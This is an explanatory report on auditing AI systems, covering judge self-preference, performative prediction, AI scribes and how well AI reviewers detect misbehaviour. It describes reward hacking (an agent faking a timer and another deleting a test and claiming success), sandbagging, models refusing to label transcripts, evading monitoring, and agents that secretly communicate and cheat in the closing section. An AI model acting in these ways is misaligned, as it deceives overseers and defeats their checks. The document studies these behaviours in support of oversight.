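A reviewer can also favour its own model family in ways that accuracy does not explain. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and then rate all the answers. People rated the same answers for qualities such as completeness and correctness. The study then estimated how much higher judges scored answers from their own family than other answers with the same human rating. GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, where a difference of 0.02 can change a ranking.

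Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the family effect they had measured fell by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Judges also do not favour their own model family in every test. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), judges from the GPT and Gemini families rated descriptions of how parts of a neural network work, and neither consistently favoured its own family. For example, the GPT judge gave GPT-5.4's descriptions an average of 0.48, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.58.

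### When Claude models assess a Claude model

A developer's safety verdict is weaker evidence when the evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate. If the models share a blind spot, they may all judge a harmful action acceptable, and their agreement would look like confirmation. This criticism applies to much of Anthropic's May 2026 safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.8.

| Part of the assessment | Amount reviewed | AI reviewers |
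|---|---|---|
| Behaviour during training | Several hundred thousand transcripts | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Probing for bad behaviour | About 2,600 sessions | Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 that rarely refuses requests |
| Adherence to Anthropic's written principles for Claude | About 1,000 transcripts | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Accuracy of the draft safety assessment | One near-final draft | Claude Mythos Preview |
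| Comparison with other developers' models | 346 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Opus 4.7 scored Opus 4.8's adherence to Anthropic's principles, and Anthropic acknowledges that the scores "may inherit that model's biases". Anthropic doubts that this explains much of Opus 4.8's strong result, citing its test of self-preference. But that test, like the one on Mythos Preview, changed only the stated author of the transcripts. A smaller Claude model had written them all, so the test could not show whether Claude reviewers overlook mistakes that Claude models tend to make. The test found no measurable bias in Opus 4.8, but it found a small one in Opus 4.7, which gave the scores.

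The criticism is weaker for the comparison with other developers' models, which the independent nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran using judge models from three companies. Opus 4.8 did better than the other publicly available models on nearly every measure. However, this comparison used only about a quarter as many scenarios as Anthropic's own audit, and had no real tools or transcripts to work from. Anthropic also published only the average of the three judges' scores, so readers cannot tell whether the Claude judge scored Opus 4.8 more favorably than the other two did.

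The assessment also used evidence besides AI reviews. The UK institute ran tests of its own design, and Anthropic's experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. But the largest parts of the assessment still depend heavily on Claude's judgement of Claude.

### A strong relative or a weaker outsider

Related reviewers can still find serious problems. Screening by Opus 4.7 helped researchers notice that, in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 was guessing how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. These findings don't show how much the two reviewers missed.

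An unrelated reviewer may be too weak to do better than the model that wrote the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared ways of reviewing code and documents, using a score that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. For code, the model that had written the work scored 40.7% as a reviewer, slightly above the 37.2% for different models. For documents, different models scored 42.1%, well above the 24.5% for the model that had written the work. Small, cheap outside models scored only 24–27% overall, below the 28.6% for same-model review.

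One review by the model that produced the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7%. Two reviews by strong outside models found about as many as the mixed pair. The reviewers' findings still overlapped more than they would have if the reviews were independent.

An outsider whose misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's can still be no better than a related model if it misses more problems overall. When two reviewers miss shares *p* and *q* of problems, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss a problem is *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). Suppose the first reviewer misses 20%. A related second reviewer that also misses 20%, with *ρ* = 0.6, leaves 13.6% of problems undetected. An outsider that misses 40%, with *ρ* = 0.3, leaves 13.9%.

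Among models of similar strength, the evidence favours using a reviewer from a different model family, at least for checking the deployed system's own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models from another family were often more useful reviewers than the model that produced the answer. Stronger models were worse at checking their own answers and better at checking those from other families. The best choice of reviewer also depends on which errors are likely. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 was best at resisting false appeals to authority, while GLM-5 was slightly better at resisting pressure to agree with the user.

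### Measuring the correlation on one's own cases

An organisation can measure *ρ* by giving both reviewers the same cases with known faults and counting what each one misses. Suppose the insurer has 200 such claims:

| | Reviewer B finds it | Reviewer B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A finds it | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| Reviewer A misses it | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

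A misses 20% of the faults, B misses 25%, and both miss 12.5%. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both miss 5%. The correlation is the difference between 12.5% and 5%, divided by √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.75), which gives 0.43. B finds 15 of the 40 faults that A missed, whereas an independent reviewer of the same quality would find 30. Kohli's estimates became stable at around 200 items, but with this table's numbers the true correlation could be about 0.15 higher or lower.

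The hard part is finding the 200 faults. The insurer can't take them from A's own flags, because A would then appear to miss nothing. It also can't treat agreement between models as the correct answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that share a consistent error leave no contradiction to detect. Staff could find real faults by reading random files, but if 2% of files have faults, they would need to read about 10,000 to find 200. It would take less reading to plant most of the faults and include as many real ones as staff can find. The insurer could then report results for each kind separately, in case the planted faults are easier to spot.

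The insurer should also run A a second time. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a code review by two models from different families, in which ten of the findings were made by only one model. Neither model repeated the review, so nobody could tell how many of the ten came from using a different model and how many from ordinary variation between runs. If a second run of A finds 10 of the 40 faults it missed the first time, then B, which found 15 of them, found only 5 more than rerunning A would.

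Giving the reviewer separate evidence may help more than using a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites another experiment in which different models voted on the same evidence and approved 62.9% of risky proposals. With independent sources, the approval rate was 22.9%. For the insurer, this would mean having the second reviewer look up the weather on the date of the storm instead of reading the deployed system's note about it.

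## What if the AI has already changed the outcomes and records under review?

Even an unbiased reviewer can reach the wrong verdict if the deployed system has changed the evidence. Later outcomes may not show whether the system's decisions were right, and the system may have written the records from recordings that nobody kept.

### An alarm that looks worse because it works

Suppose a hospital uses an AI alarm to warn staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alarm flags 80 of these and 120 others. Staff treat everyone it flags, which prevents 60 of the 80 from deteriorating. A reviewer then checks the alarm's warnings against the patients' files.

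| | Would have deteriorated untreated | Deteriorated, according to the files |
|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged patients | 80 | 20 |
| 800 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| All 1,000 patients | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 80 / 200 = 40% | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80 / 100 = 80% | 20 / 40 = 50% |

In the records, the 60 patients the alarm helped save look like false alarms. If treatment had saved all 80, the alarm's precision and sensitivity would both appear to be zero.

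Even a careful reader of the files couldn't avoid this mistake, because a much worse alarm could produce exactly the same counts. This would happen in a healthier ward where only 40 patients are at risk, the alarm flags 20 of them along with 180 others, and the treatment helps nobody.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the problem with a published model that makes predictions from health records. They edited the records as though staff had treated more of the flagged patients, often successfully. The model's AUROC fell substantially, although its predictions had not changed. In further simulations, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points made sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was, and precision about 65% lower. These simulations show how large the error can get, but not how large it is in real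 hospitals. A hospital that trusted such figures might stop using a model that was saving patients.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. The obvious explanation is a poor model, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) cites this test as the kind of result that could also come from a model that prompted successful treatment. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figures alone.

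### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. The idea is older than machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Traffic forecasts can likewise turn out wrong because drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy.

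Developers normally judge a model by its average loss:

E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*

Here *θ* stands for the model, *z* is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on that case. *D* is the population of cases, and E means the average over it. This formula treats the population as fixed. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues replaced *D* with *D*(*θ*), a population that depends on the model:

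E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The model can now reduce the loss either by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. In the hospital, *D*(*θ*) is the ward with the alarm, where 40 patients deteriorate. To judge the alarm's predictions, the reviewer needs to know about the ward without the alarm, where 100 would deteriorate, but there are no records of that ward.

Retraining can make things worse if the hospital trains a new alarm on the latest files without accounting for treatment. The new alarm will then learn that patients like the 60 the earlier alarm saved usually recover, and it may stop flagging them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a repeated cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then changes the data.

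The cycle may eventually settle on a model that fits the data it helps to create, but the outcomes may still be bad. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however much the predictions influence them. He also showed that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### A forecast that looks accurate because it does harm

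Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a medical centre that wants to treat fewer dying cancer patients with radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

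To see how this affects the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Sixty of those with slow-growing tumours survive six months, with or without radiotherapy. Forty of those with fast-growing tumours survive with radiotherapy, and 25 survive without it. Before deployment, everyone got radiotherapy and the model's AUROC was 0.60. After deployment, 15 more patients die within six months but the AUROC rises to 0.68, so a reviewer who looked only at accuracy would report an improvement.

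Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. The hospital alarm is the reverse, a beneficial self-defeating one, and its AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.66 because it works. They worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting:

| Patients whom doctors treat under the model | Who got treatment before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
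| Those with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table applies only if there are two kinds of patient, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The researchers offer it for judging past deployments that never had a proper trial, not as a substitute for one. Still, their simulations produced harmful models without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

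Checking calibration does not solve the problem either. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where that made no difference. In the hospital, 40% of flagged patients would have deteriorated without the alarm. If 40% still deteriorate with it, the alarm has not reduced deterioration. Yet the researchers found that plans by US and European medicines regulators for monitoring medical AI focus mainly on predictive performance.

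### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the deployment prevents an outcome from appearing. For example, a bank learns whether a customer repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the system's decisions determine which cases get a known outcome, or label.

Suppose a bank's AI refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of the 700 borrowers default. The bank can count those 35 approvals as mistakes, but it cannot tell whether 50 or 290 of the refused applicants would have repaid. A reviewer who scores the AI only on known outcomes will miss every wrong refusal. The home insurer has the same problem with customers who give up after a wrong refusal.

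Predictive policing creates a feedback loop because forecasts direct patrols, and police find more crime where they patrol more. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. If an auditor compared such forecasts with later arrests, the two could agree partly because the forecasts had determined where officers looked.

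Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a district. The police draw a ball, patrol that district, and add another ball of the same colour if they find a crime. If patrols find crime even slightly more often in one district, that district's colour eventually dominates the urn, and nearly all patrols go there. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it. The researchers corrected for this by counting discovered crimes less often in districts the police were more likely to patrol. Both studies relied on models and simulations, so they show that the loop can occur but do not measure how often it has misled a police force.

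### When AI writes the notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, which can undermine an audit that checks those notes for required items. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "hallucinated compliance", in which a note includes standard sections describing things nobody discussed or did. If a scribe adds a line about a physical examination that never took place, the note passes the audit because of that error.

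Few hospitals can check afterwards what an AI scribe left out of a note, because they would need a record of the conversation as well as the note. For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) kept the transcript, the AI's first draft and the doctor's final note for 248 patient visits at a Melbourne emergency department. Doctors made 872 additions to the drafts, and 722 of these (83%) restored information that was in the transcript but that the AI had left out.

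A reviewer who had only the final notes would not have known about any of these omissions. A reviewer who also had the drafts would have seen what the doctor added, but not whether it was restored from the conversation or new. The count still misses anything that both the AI and the doctor left out of the note. The matching also seems to have relied on a language model, and the authors' listed affiliations include the scribe's vendor.

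How much a doctor edits an AI's draft is poor evidence of the draft's quality. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), doctors changed a median of 9% of the AI's words and left 143 of 960 notes untouched. They may have changed so little because the drafts were good or because they were in a hurry. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects differences in habit and specialty as well as in accuracy. The vendor's editing figures covered only those 960 of the 7,545 notes.

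### Axon's Draft One and the missing first draft

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes police reports from the cameras' audio. Officers are supposed to correct the draft and sign a statement that they have reviewed it. The digital rights group EFF (2025) investigated the program and found that Axon did not store the drafts. An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". An auditor could therefore see the finished report but not which parts the AI had written.

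Some police forces could not list the reports written with AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a disclosure in each report, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 from about four months. EFF opposes police use of AI to write reports, but its account of the missing drafts rests on Axon's statements and manuals.

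Axon has since changed the product. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), US police forces can now keep the original AI draft, and can run a report on how their officers use the program. The setting that keeps drafts is off by default. Even when it is on, Axon does not save the officer's edited versions, or the extra details that an officer types or speaks before the AI writes the draft. What an auditor can establish depends on which records survive:

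| Records available | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed report | Whether the report is complete and consistent | Which words the AI wrote |
| Report and usage log | Who used Draft One, and on which recordings | What the draft contained |
| Report, log and original draft | What changed between the draft and the report | Whether the draft was accurate |
| All of these and the recording | Whether the draft matches the recording | Whether an unsupported statement came from the AI or from the officer's unsaved details |

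The log records whether the officer supplied extra details. If the officer supplied none, an auditor can be much more confident that an unsupported statement in the draft came from the AI. An auditor could not recover a missing draft by running the program again on the same recording, because the AI could word it differently and Axon may have changed the model.

Draft One has other safeguards, but they are weak evidence that an officer read the draft carefully. A police force can require officers to change 10% to 40% of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. It can also have the program insert absurd errors, such as a spy network of squirrels, which officers must remove before they submit the report. Officers can find these errors without checking details such as a number plate.

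Real mistakes vary in the same way. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that AI report software in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, after it picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Any reader would notice that error. But officers in Lafayette who were testing a simpler Axon product, Form One, complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when the footage made them clear. Once a wrong name is in a signed report, an auditor may not notice it without the recording.

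California's *Penal Code section 13663* now requires a police force to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a log of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The section sets no retention period for the footage itself. Without the footage, an auditor can see what the officer changed but not whether the AI was right. Ordinary storage settings can create such gaps in the record even if nobody falsifies a transcript.

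### What it costs to keep the sources

Recordings and transcripts of medical conversations are sensitive. They may include details about relatives who never agreed to the recording, as *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026) points out. Lawyers could request the transcripts in a malpractice case, and hackers could steal them. These are real reasons to delete recordings, even though deletion also protects the vendor and the hospital from scrutiny.

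*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a clinic would keep the audio, with restricted access, until the doctor has checked the transcript, or for a short fixed period while reviewers check a sample. The clinic would then delete the audio and keep transcripts without patients' names for later audits. This would catch many transcription errors with a modest loss of privacy, but it would not help with a complaint that arrives a year later and depends on what the patient actually said.

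An organisation can also collect outcomes separately from the deployed system. The insurer could have staff phone a random sample of customers with refused claims and ask what was damaged and why they did not complain. This would reveal some of the wrong refusals that do not show up as wrong in its files, though some customers would not answer and others might exaggerate. Independent collection would help less in the hospital, because even an accurate national register would list the 60 saved patients as people who never deteriorated.

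### Holdouts and the patients who go without

A holdout avoids this problem by showing the reviewer what happens without the AI. The hospital could run the alarm for 100 randomly chosen patients and record its flags without showing them to staff. On average, 10 of these patients would deteriorate and the alarm would have flagged 8 of them, which gives the true sensitivity of 80%.

But the hospital can learn little from such a small holdout. If the alarm flags 8 of 10 patients who deteriorate, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A holdout of 1,000 patients, from a larger hospital, would narrow the range to about 71% to 87%. In this example, though, about 60 of those patients would deteriorate when the alarm could have saved them. The real number would probably be lower, since nurses would notice some of them without an alarm.

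Holdouts do less harm elsewhere. If the insurer sends a customer's claim to staff, the customer may wait a few extra days. The bank could lend to 30 of its 300 refused applicants, chosen at random. If 24 repaid, it would estimate that about 240 of the 300 would have done so. It would lose money on the other six loans.

The ethical objection to a holdout, that it denies some people help for the sake of better statistics, is weak when a system is new, because nobody yet knows whether it helps. The radiotherapy model would have seemed helpful too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model, then compares how their patients fare with the patients of caregivers who lack it. If a hospital has to introduce the alarm one ward at a time, it can draw lots for the order without delaying the overall rollout.

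The objection becomes much stronger once there is good evidence that the system works and staff rely on it. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding its output may then put patients at risk or unfairly reduce their care. A hospital should not keep a large permanent holdout just to make its audits easier. It could limit the holdout to patients near the alarm's cut-off, for whom the benefit is least certain, but it would then learn little about those at highest risk.

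Ansari and colleagues suggest estimating the missing outcomes instead. Their method requires the alarm's effect on the share of patients who deteriorate, which in the hospital is 4% − 10%, or −6 percentage points. The corrected figures are:

precision = 0.10 + 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.40

sensitivity = 1 − 0.02 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.80

The hospital's files contain the share of patients flagged, 0.20, and the share who deteriorated without a flag, 0.02. The 0.06 is not in the files, so the hospital has to estimate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it because of the alarm. If the hospital believed that treatment had saved 30 patients when it had saved 60, it would calculate precision as 25% and sensitivity as 71%.

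The estimate also assumes that the hospital has accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and the hospital cannot test that assumption. The hospital could get a direct measurement by running the alarm silently before launch, without taking the alarm away from anyone who already had it. That measurement becomes less reliable as patients and treatments change, so the hospital would still have to decide when it was too old to use.

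## How many problems do AI auditors find, and how many do they miss?

In tests on transcripts with known answers, the best AI reviewers caught between about 80% and nearly all of the misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of the sound transcripts. They did much worse on subtle sabotage. Even a reviewer that catches 80% of misbehaviour can raise dozens of false alarms for each real problem, because real problems are often rare.

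### Transcripts that people had labelled

Researchers need transcripts with known problems to measure how many a reviewer misses. METR (2025) published a collection of these called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It holds 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, and concentrates on reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or ignoring the rules instead of doing the task as intended. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

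METR found 103 transcripts in which models had hacked the reward without being prompted to. It found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it created some by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or imitate a weaker model, and to avoid getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its visible reasoning, so METR had another model reword those passages, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for example. This produced 1,505 transcripts. People also checked 1,014 transcripts without such behavior for comparison.

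Several OpenAI and Anthropic models then scored transcripts from 0 to 10. METR measured detection at a 5% false alarm rate because its staff had time to check about that many false alarms. The best models caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the agent's code.

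AI auditors missed some blatant problems. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scorer would record a thousandth of the true running time. A comment in the code explained the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers.

A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the test with two of METR's reviewers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Different instructions might have prevented the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept close to METR's wording so that they could compare the results. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior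 But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging. Sandbagging detection had therefore barely improved in a year.

### Harder material

The share of problems an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on what it reads. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models detect reward hacking in six collections. For the four strongest reviewers with complete results, detection rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and a similar collection, where agents use tools over many steps, than on the other four. The collections differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the gap. With the same instructions and cut-off, reviewers' false alarm rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

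Careful sabotage is even harder to detect. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach the wrong conclusion. In one, the expert skipped an available technique so that an experiment that should have worked appeared to fail. The records of the experiments contained commands, file changes and a final report, but not the expert's thoughts.

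Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the 33 planted faults, more than any other model tested. Its AUROC for telling sabotaged experiments from honest ones was 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-6 Astra had about the same AUROC but fully identified only 26% of the faults.

### Eighty real problems among 5,075 flags

Suppose the insurer's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a year, and 100 of them contain a real problem. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate finds 80 of the 100. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound transcripts. Staff therefore receive 5,075 flags, and about 1 in 63 is real. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 850 hours.

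The other 20 problems are among the 94,925 transcripts that the reviewer passed, and staff would have to read nearly all of those to be sure of finding them. The reviewer is therefore of little use if the insurer has to compensate every affected customer. It is still useful if the insurer only wants examples to learn from, because staff will find problems about 16 times as fast by reading flagged transcripts as by reading transcripts at random.

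The number of false alarms grows with the number of transcripts scanned. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean at most 65 false alarms in the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues had for their investigation. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), and the same rate there would mean about 24 million false alarms.

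A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but causes more misses, and even a very low false alarm rate may still be too high when real cases are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of cases are real, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. METR's reviewers also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which left few useful cut-offs.

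### From the number of flags to the number of problems

The insurer can apply its earlier correction to these transcripts too. If *π* is the prevalence, and *s* and *a* are again the sensitivity and the false alarm rate, the share of transcripts flagged is

*f* = *sπ* + *a*(1 − *π*)

The *sπ* term comes from real problems and the *a*(1 − *π*) term from false alarms. Solving for *π* gives the correction, (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. Here it gives (0.05075 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.1%, which is correct.

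But the numerator is tiny, so a small mistake in the assumed rates can make the estimate badly wrong. The table shows what happens if the insurer assumes 80% and 5% but the true rates differ.

| True sensitivity | True false alarm rate | Flags | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 5,075 | 0.100% |
| 60% | 5% | 5,055 | 0.073% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 4,975 | −0.033% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 5,175 | 0.233% |

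The 60% row shows the earlier case of a reviewer that is lenient towards a closely related model. This leniency makes the estimate about a quarter too low at any prevalence. An error in the false alarm rate matters more when problems are rare. An error of 0.1 percentage points moves the estimate by about 0.13 points, which is more than the prevalence in this example.

The same mistake would hardly matter if 10% of transcripts had problems, since the estimate would be 9.9%. It would also be tolerable at 2%, where the estimate would be about 1.9%. Some real problems are that common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and of overstating success in a similar share.

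Chance adds more error. Even if the insurer knew both rates exactly, the number of false alarms could easily be 135 higher or lower than expected, which would put the estimate anywhere from below zero to about 0.28%. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating prevalence. That is reasonable for common problems, but not for a problem that occurs in one transcript in a thousand, unless the collection is far larger than this one.

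A negative estimate at least shows the reader that something is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review that uses the same correction, replaces negative estimates with zero. This is a common convention, but an audit that follows it should also publish the original figure. Otherwise the directors could take 0% to mean that the agents made no mistakes.

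If the reviewer flags nothing, neither the correction nor any other formula can recover the true number of problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI reviewer of agents that handle customer transactions. The reviewer caught about a fifth of the known kinds of problem and flagged nothing in one set of conversations.

### Measuring the error rates for each deployed system

An AI reviewer's error rates can change with the system it reviews, so measuring them once and using them for every system saves work but can give wrong results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI reviewers mark biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the uncorrected marks from one reviewer, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' marks with one shared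 set of error rates, Gemma fell 33 points behind.

The correction made the result worse because Mistral Large was much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. Leniency toward its own model family cannot explain this, since Mistral Large comes from a different developer than either model. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left a margin of error too wide to be useful. The insurer should therefore measure the reviewer's error rates again whenever it replaces the system that sorts its claims.

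The insurer can measure sensitivity by planting known faults in transcripts from the deployed system and counting how many the reviewer flags. With 200 planted faults, a measured sensitivity of 80% would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

To measure the false alarm rate, staff can read a random sample of transcripts and see how many of the sound ones the reviewer flagged. Measuring a 5% rate to within 0.1 points would take about 180,000 sound transcripts, which is more than the insurer has. A sample of 1,014 transcripts, the number METR checked, would measure the rate only to within about 1.3 points.

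The insurer can avoid this problem by having staff read a random sample of the flags instead. The estimate is then

prevalence = share of transcripts flagged × share of flags that are real / sensitivity

If staff read 1,000 of the 5,075 flags, they should find about 16 real problems. The estimated rate of real problems is then 0.05075 × 0.016 / 0.80, or about 0.1%. The true rate could be from roughly 0.06% to 0.16%, but a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can no longer make the estimate negative.

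Staff should also read some transcripts that the reviewer passed, in case they contain a kind of problem that nobody thought to plant. This check is weak when problems are rare. If staff read 1,000 of these transcripts and find nothing wrong, up to about 0.3% of all the transcripts the reviewer passed could still have problems.

Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, which starts from people's results on their sample and adjusts them using the AI's verdicts. If the AI is a poor reviewer, the method gives its verdicts little weight. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly in biology, although it overstated Gemma's lead.

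### Staged misbehaviour and mistaken labels

METR warns that its staged sandbagging is often obvious and that real sandbagging may leave nothing to find in a transcript. The 80% figure is therefore better evidence about sandbagging that a model openly plans in its reasoning than about sandbagging that it hides. All the staged examples also came from one model.

Tests on whole models had similar results. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a person working with an AI auditor had identified three models that overtly sabotaged work, without flagging two harmless ones. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions, and the auditors could not reliably tell which were sandbagging. Neither test used enough models to estimate an error rate.

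Everyday misbehaviour can also look different from sabotage. Zhang describes an agent that deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. An insurer that planted only sabotage would not learn how often its reviewer catches this sort of exaggeration. Hall and Thompson added a second collection to their study, made up of risky actions agents took while working for users.

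Human labels can be wrong too. MALT includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes to be sound but did not check individually, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be mistaken. If the insurer measured false alarms on a set like this, a reviewer that flags 5% of sound transcripts would appear to flag about 9.5%, because its correct flags on mislabeled transcripts would count as false alarms. METR avoided this error by testing reviewers only on transcripts that people had checked.

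People can miss many problems even when they check carefully. Shenoy and colleagues gave 25 people AI assistance, the ability to run experiments and up to 90 minutes to check each research record. The participants' AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than chance (0.5), and they fully identified only 17% of the planted faults they encountered. Nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 faults. The best AI reviewers scored higher, but the study was too small to show they were better. One person devised all the sabotage, so other people's sabotage might be easier or harder to catch. If the insurer's problems were this subtle, staff who read a random sample would miss most of them, and their estimate would be too low however large the sample.

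## What happened when AI agents helped investigate the Hugging Face incident?

AI agents made it possible for three people to reconstruct most of the Hugging Face incident in six days. The agents also sometimes described misconduct too charitably and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to message one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Most of those were looking for clues about how the test was scored, so they could cheat without getting caught.

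### Six days at OpenAI

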